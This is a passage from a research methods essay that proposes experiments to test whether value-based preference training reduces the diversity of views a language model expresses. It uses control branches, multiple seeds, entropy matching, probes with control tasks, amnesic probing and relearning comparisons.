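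The value pairs shouldn't cover ageing parents or any other contested question in the test. If raters favour one side of a dispute, the model learns that side directly, which can narrow the range of views it gives by default. The open question is whether training in honesty and harmlessness also removes views it was never meant to affect.

Training on a small formatting preference can have a surprisingly large effect. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. When the preferred answers had three headings and the rejected ones had two, the trained model wrote 81.1, making almost every word a heading. When both had three, it wrote 6.1. Researchers would therefore need to stop training the formatting branch well before its text becomes incoherent. The second result suggests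 that preference training changes little when there is no consistent preference to learn, so such training would be a suitable baseline.

In an invented example, the SFT model has a diversity score of 0.40, the no-preference branch 0.38, the formatting branch 0.28 and the value branch 0.25. Of the value branch's total loss of 0.15, 0.02 comes from further training of any kind, 0.10 from learning a consistent preference, and only 0.03 from values specifically. Simply comparing scores before and after value training would overstate the effect of values fivefold.

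### Several strengths, several seeds

Headings are probably easier to learn than honesty, so the same number of updates may not train both branches equally strongly. Researchers should train each branch at several values of β, save checkpoints during training, and compare branches at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The formatting branch's divergence could come entirely from headings, so they should also compare branches that have learned their own preferences equally well, as measured on preference pairs not used in training.

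Two runs with identical data and settings will also differ, because the order of the examples depends on a random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually report. With only one run per branch, a difference of 0.03 could therefore easily arise by chance.

It helps to compare branches within each seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) did this for five seeds, subtracting the SFT model's score from the DPO model's. On one of its measures, the average gain was 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five post-training paths on three models with three seeds each, so experiments with several branches and seeds are feasible, at least for small models.

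### Matching quality and entropy

All branches should answer in the same format. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices are narrower when they answer in a structured format meant for software than when they write prose. Researchers should also strip the headings before comparing answers, or the formatting branch will look different simply because of its headings.

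Researchers can compare the models at equal quality by using the temperature sweep from *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), which samples each model at many temperatures and plots quality against diversity. If the value branch offers fewer views at every level of quality, better answers or a single temperature setting can't fully explain its lower variety. The people who judge quality should include some who hold the views in question, since an aligned model used as a judge might mark those views down.

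Matching the models' entropy by adjusting temperature shows whether training has made the model more predictable or changed which views it favours. Suppose the SFT model recommends staying 60 per cent of the time, moving 30 per cent and hiring a carer 10 per cent. If the formatting branch gives these answers 78, 20 and 2 per cent of the time, a temperature of 2 almost restores the original shares. If the value branch instead gives them 78, 2 and 20 per cent of the time, its entropy is the same, but a temperature of 2 gives about 60, 10 and 30. No positive temperature can put moving back in second place, because temperature doesn't change the order of the answers.

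Matching entropy by adjusting temperature works neatly only when the temperature applies to whole answers. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) proves that this kind of temperature changes a model's distribution as little as possible for a given entropy. In practice, models apply temperature word by word. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 matched the entropy of the training data but produced worse text. It is therefore most useful to match entropy when comparing short choices and to match quality when comparing full answers.

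Researchers should report the unmatched results as well. If a model advises nearly every daughter to stay, raising the temperature can hide this in the study, but users will still get the same advice.

### Why a probe needs a control

To check whether a branch still distinguishes the two views internally, researchers would train a probe on its activations for texts that argue for duty or for independence. But a successful probe may have learned the task on its own, without relying much on the model's representations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to check this.

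Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
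|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because this probe can learn almost any labelling. Selectivity also matters when researchers compare models. A linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on a version whose upper layers had never been trained, so the probe on the trained layer depended much less on memorised words. The accuracies alone, 96.6 and 96.3 per cent, would suggest that training added almost nothing.

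In a test of views, the probe might recognise writers instead of opinions. Suppose 200 people each write several arguments for one side. As a control, researchers would assign each writer a side by coin toss and train a second probe on those labels. If accuracy on the real labels stays level after value training but selectivity (the gap between the two probes' accuracies) falls, the distinction between views may have weakened, with the first probe relying more on recognising writers. Testing on new writers and new situations would also help guard against this error.

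*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels create an unnatural task that is best solved by pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method looked the least selective when tested with control tasks and the most selective by other tests. So selectivity is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much information a model represents.

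Researchers should train a new probe on each branch and also test the SFT model's probe there. If the SFT probe fails and the new one succeeds, the representation has moved rather than disappeared. Crosscoders could add detail, as long as researchers check that latents that seem to vanish are really missing.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A selective probe shows that the distinction is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this by removing the information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. It found that a probe's accuracy on a property is a poor guide to whether the model uses that property.

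Here, researchers would tell a model to argue for moving, then remove the direction in its activations that separates duty from independence. If the argument gets weaker, the model was probably using that direction. But removing anything may do some damage, so *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two further checks. Removing an equal amount of random information should do less harm, and putting the original information back should restore the behaviour.

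If a branch no longer argues for moving when told to, researchers would strengthen the direction in its activations instead of relying on the prompt. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some precedent. Its probes on single attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B detected political leanings with up to 90 per cent accuracy, and shifting the outputs of 256 heads moved the model's answers towards the intended ideology. The direction must come from the branch's own activations, because one copied from the SFT model could supply what the branch has lost.

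If strengthening the representation brings the argument back, the representation survived and can still affect the text. If the argument doesn't return, the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) found that changes in very early or very late layers either distorted the activations badly or barely altered them.

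### Retraining and the model that never knew

If a view comes back after a few examples, the model probably still represented it, as when Dierking and colleagues restored steerability by training on recognition questions. But a capable model may also learn an entirely new view quickly, so the number of examples needs to be compared with the number it takes to teach the model a new view.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison for languages in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small model (34 million parameters) on mixed English and French, then continued on English alone. Within 100 updates, it almost stopped writing French. When they returned it to mixed text then, its French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 or more updates on English, relearning French took nearly as long as learning it took a model that had only ever seen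 English.

The English-only model still learned French faster than a network with random weights, because the two languages share structure. Anyone who compared a model only with the random network could have concluded that it had retained French when it had retained only English. To test whether a model has retained a view, the right comparison is likewise a model trained on text about families, duty and money, but not on text expressing that view.

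No such model exists for filial duty, because the topic is all over the internet. Researchers could instead invent a sect with its own teaching on inheritance and include texts about it in the pretraining of one copy of a small model but not another. Both copies would go through the same SFT and the same three branches. If value training has destroyed the teaching in the first copy, that copy should need about as many examples to relearn it as the second needs to learn it.

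Researchers need both slow relearning and a failed probe before they call a representation lost, because relearning can be slow even when the representation remains. Luo and colleagues trained models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent ways, then continued training with half of those ways left out. The models became slower to relearn the omitted forms, although probes could still read them almost perfectly. Further training had made the omitted forms less and less probable, and the models had to undo that first. The relearning test used one seed.

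Fast recovery can also mislead if the retraining examples themselves teach the view. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erased knowledge can return after fine-tuning on unrelated material, which suggests an extra check. If the sect's teaching returns after such fine-tuning, the model must have retained it.

The grammar experiments also give reason to expect that internal losses, if they occur, won't be specific to values. If the learning rate η is the size of each update, t updates in the same direction move a weight by about ηt, while t updates in random directions move it by about η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make a consistent push take 10 times as many updates to move a weight the same distance, and random drift 100 times as many. With that cut, the models took about 10 times as many updates to stop producing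 the missing forms and about 100 times as many to lose the representations. When Luo and colleagues stopped the loss function from pushing down forms that were already very unlikely, the representations faded just as before. Pulling the weights firmly towards their starting values preserved the representations.

If preference training works the same way as SFT, the no-preference branch should eventually lose about as much internal diversity as the value branch. This is a prediction for the experiment, because Luo and colleagues tested only SFT.

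### What would refute each explanation

Researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference matters, or a noisy experiment will seem to rule out every explanation. Some explanations are then fairly easy to refute. If views disappear even among the answers their own adherents rate as good, training removed more than errors. If the gap in diversity persists when answers share a format, at every level of quality, and on measures that agree with human readers, the metric and sampling settings can't explain it. If the model argues for a view on request noticeably worse than the SFT model did, training changed more than its default answers.

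If an aligned model recovers a view quickly with further training, its representation of that view was not lost, provided that a copy that never had the view learns it slowly. If the aligned model recovers the view as slowly as that copy learns it, and newly trained probes find nothing beyond their controls, the view is not merely hard to elicit. If a plain instruction still produces a full argument for the view, the view is not hard to elicit.

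The results refute the explanation that other post-training causes the loss of diversity only if the value branch loses more than the formatting branch at the same strength, consistently across seeds. If both lose the same amount, it made no difference that the preferences were about values, at least for this model and method.

Even if the value branch lost more variety than the formatting branch, that would show only that DPO on these preferences reduces variety. To test whether the loss is unavoidable, researchers could add a branch that learns the same values with a separate reward for variety. If this branch becomes as honest and harmless as the ordinary value branch and keeps as many views as the formatting branch, alignment doesn't require the extra loss.
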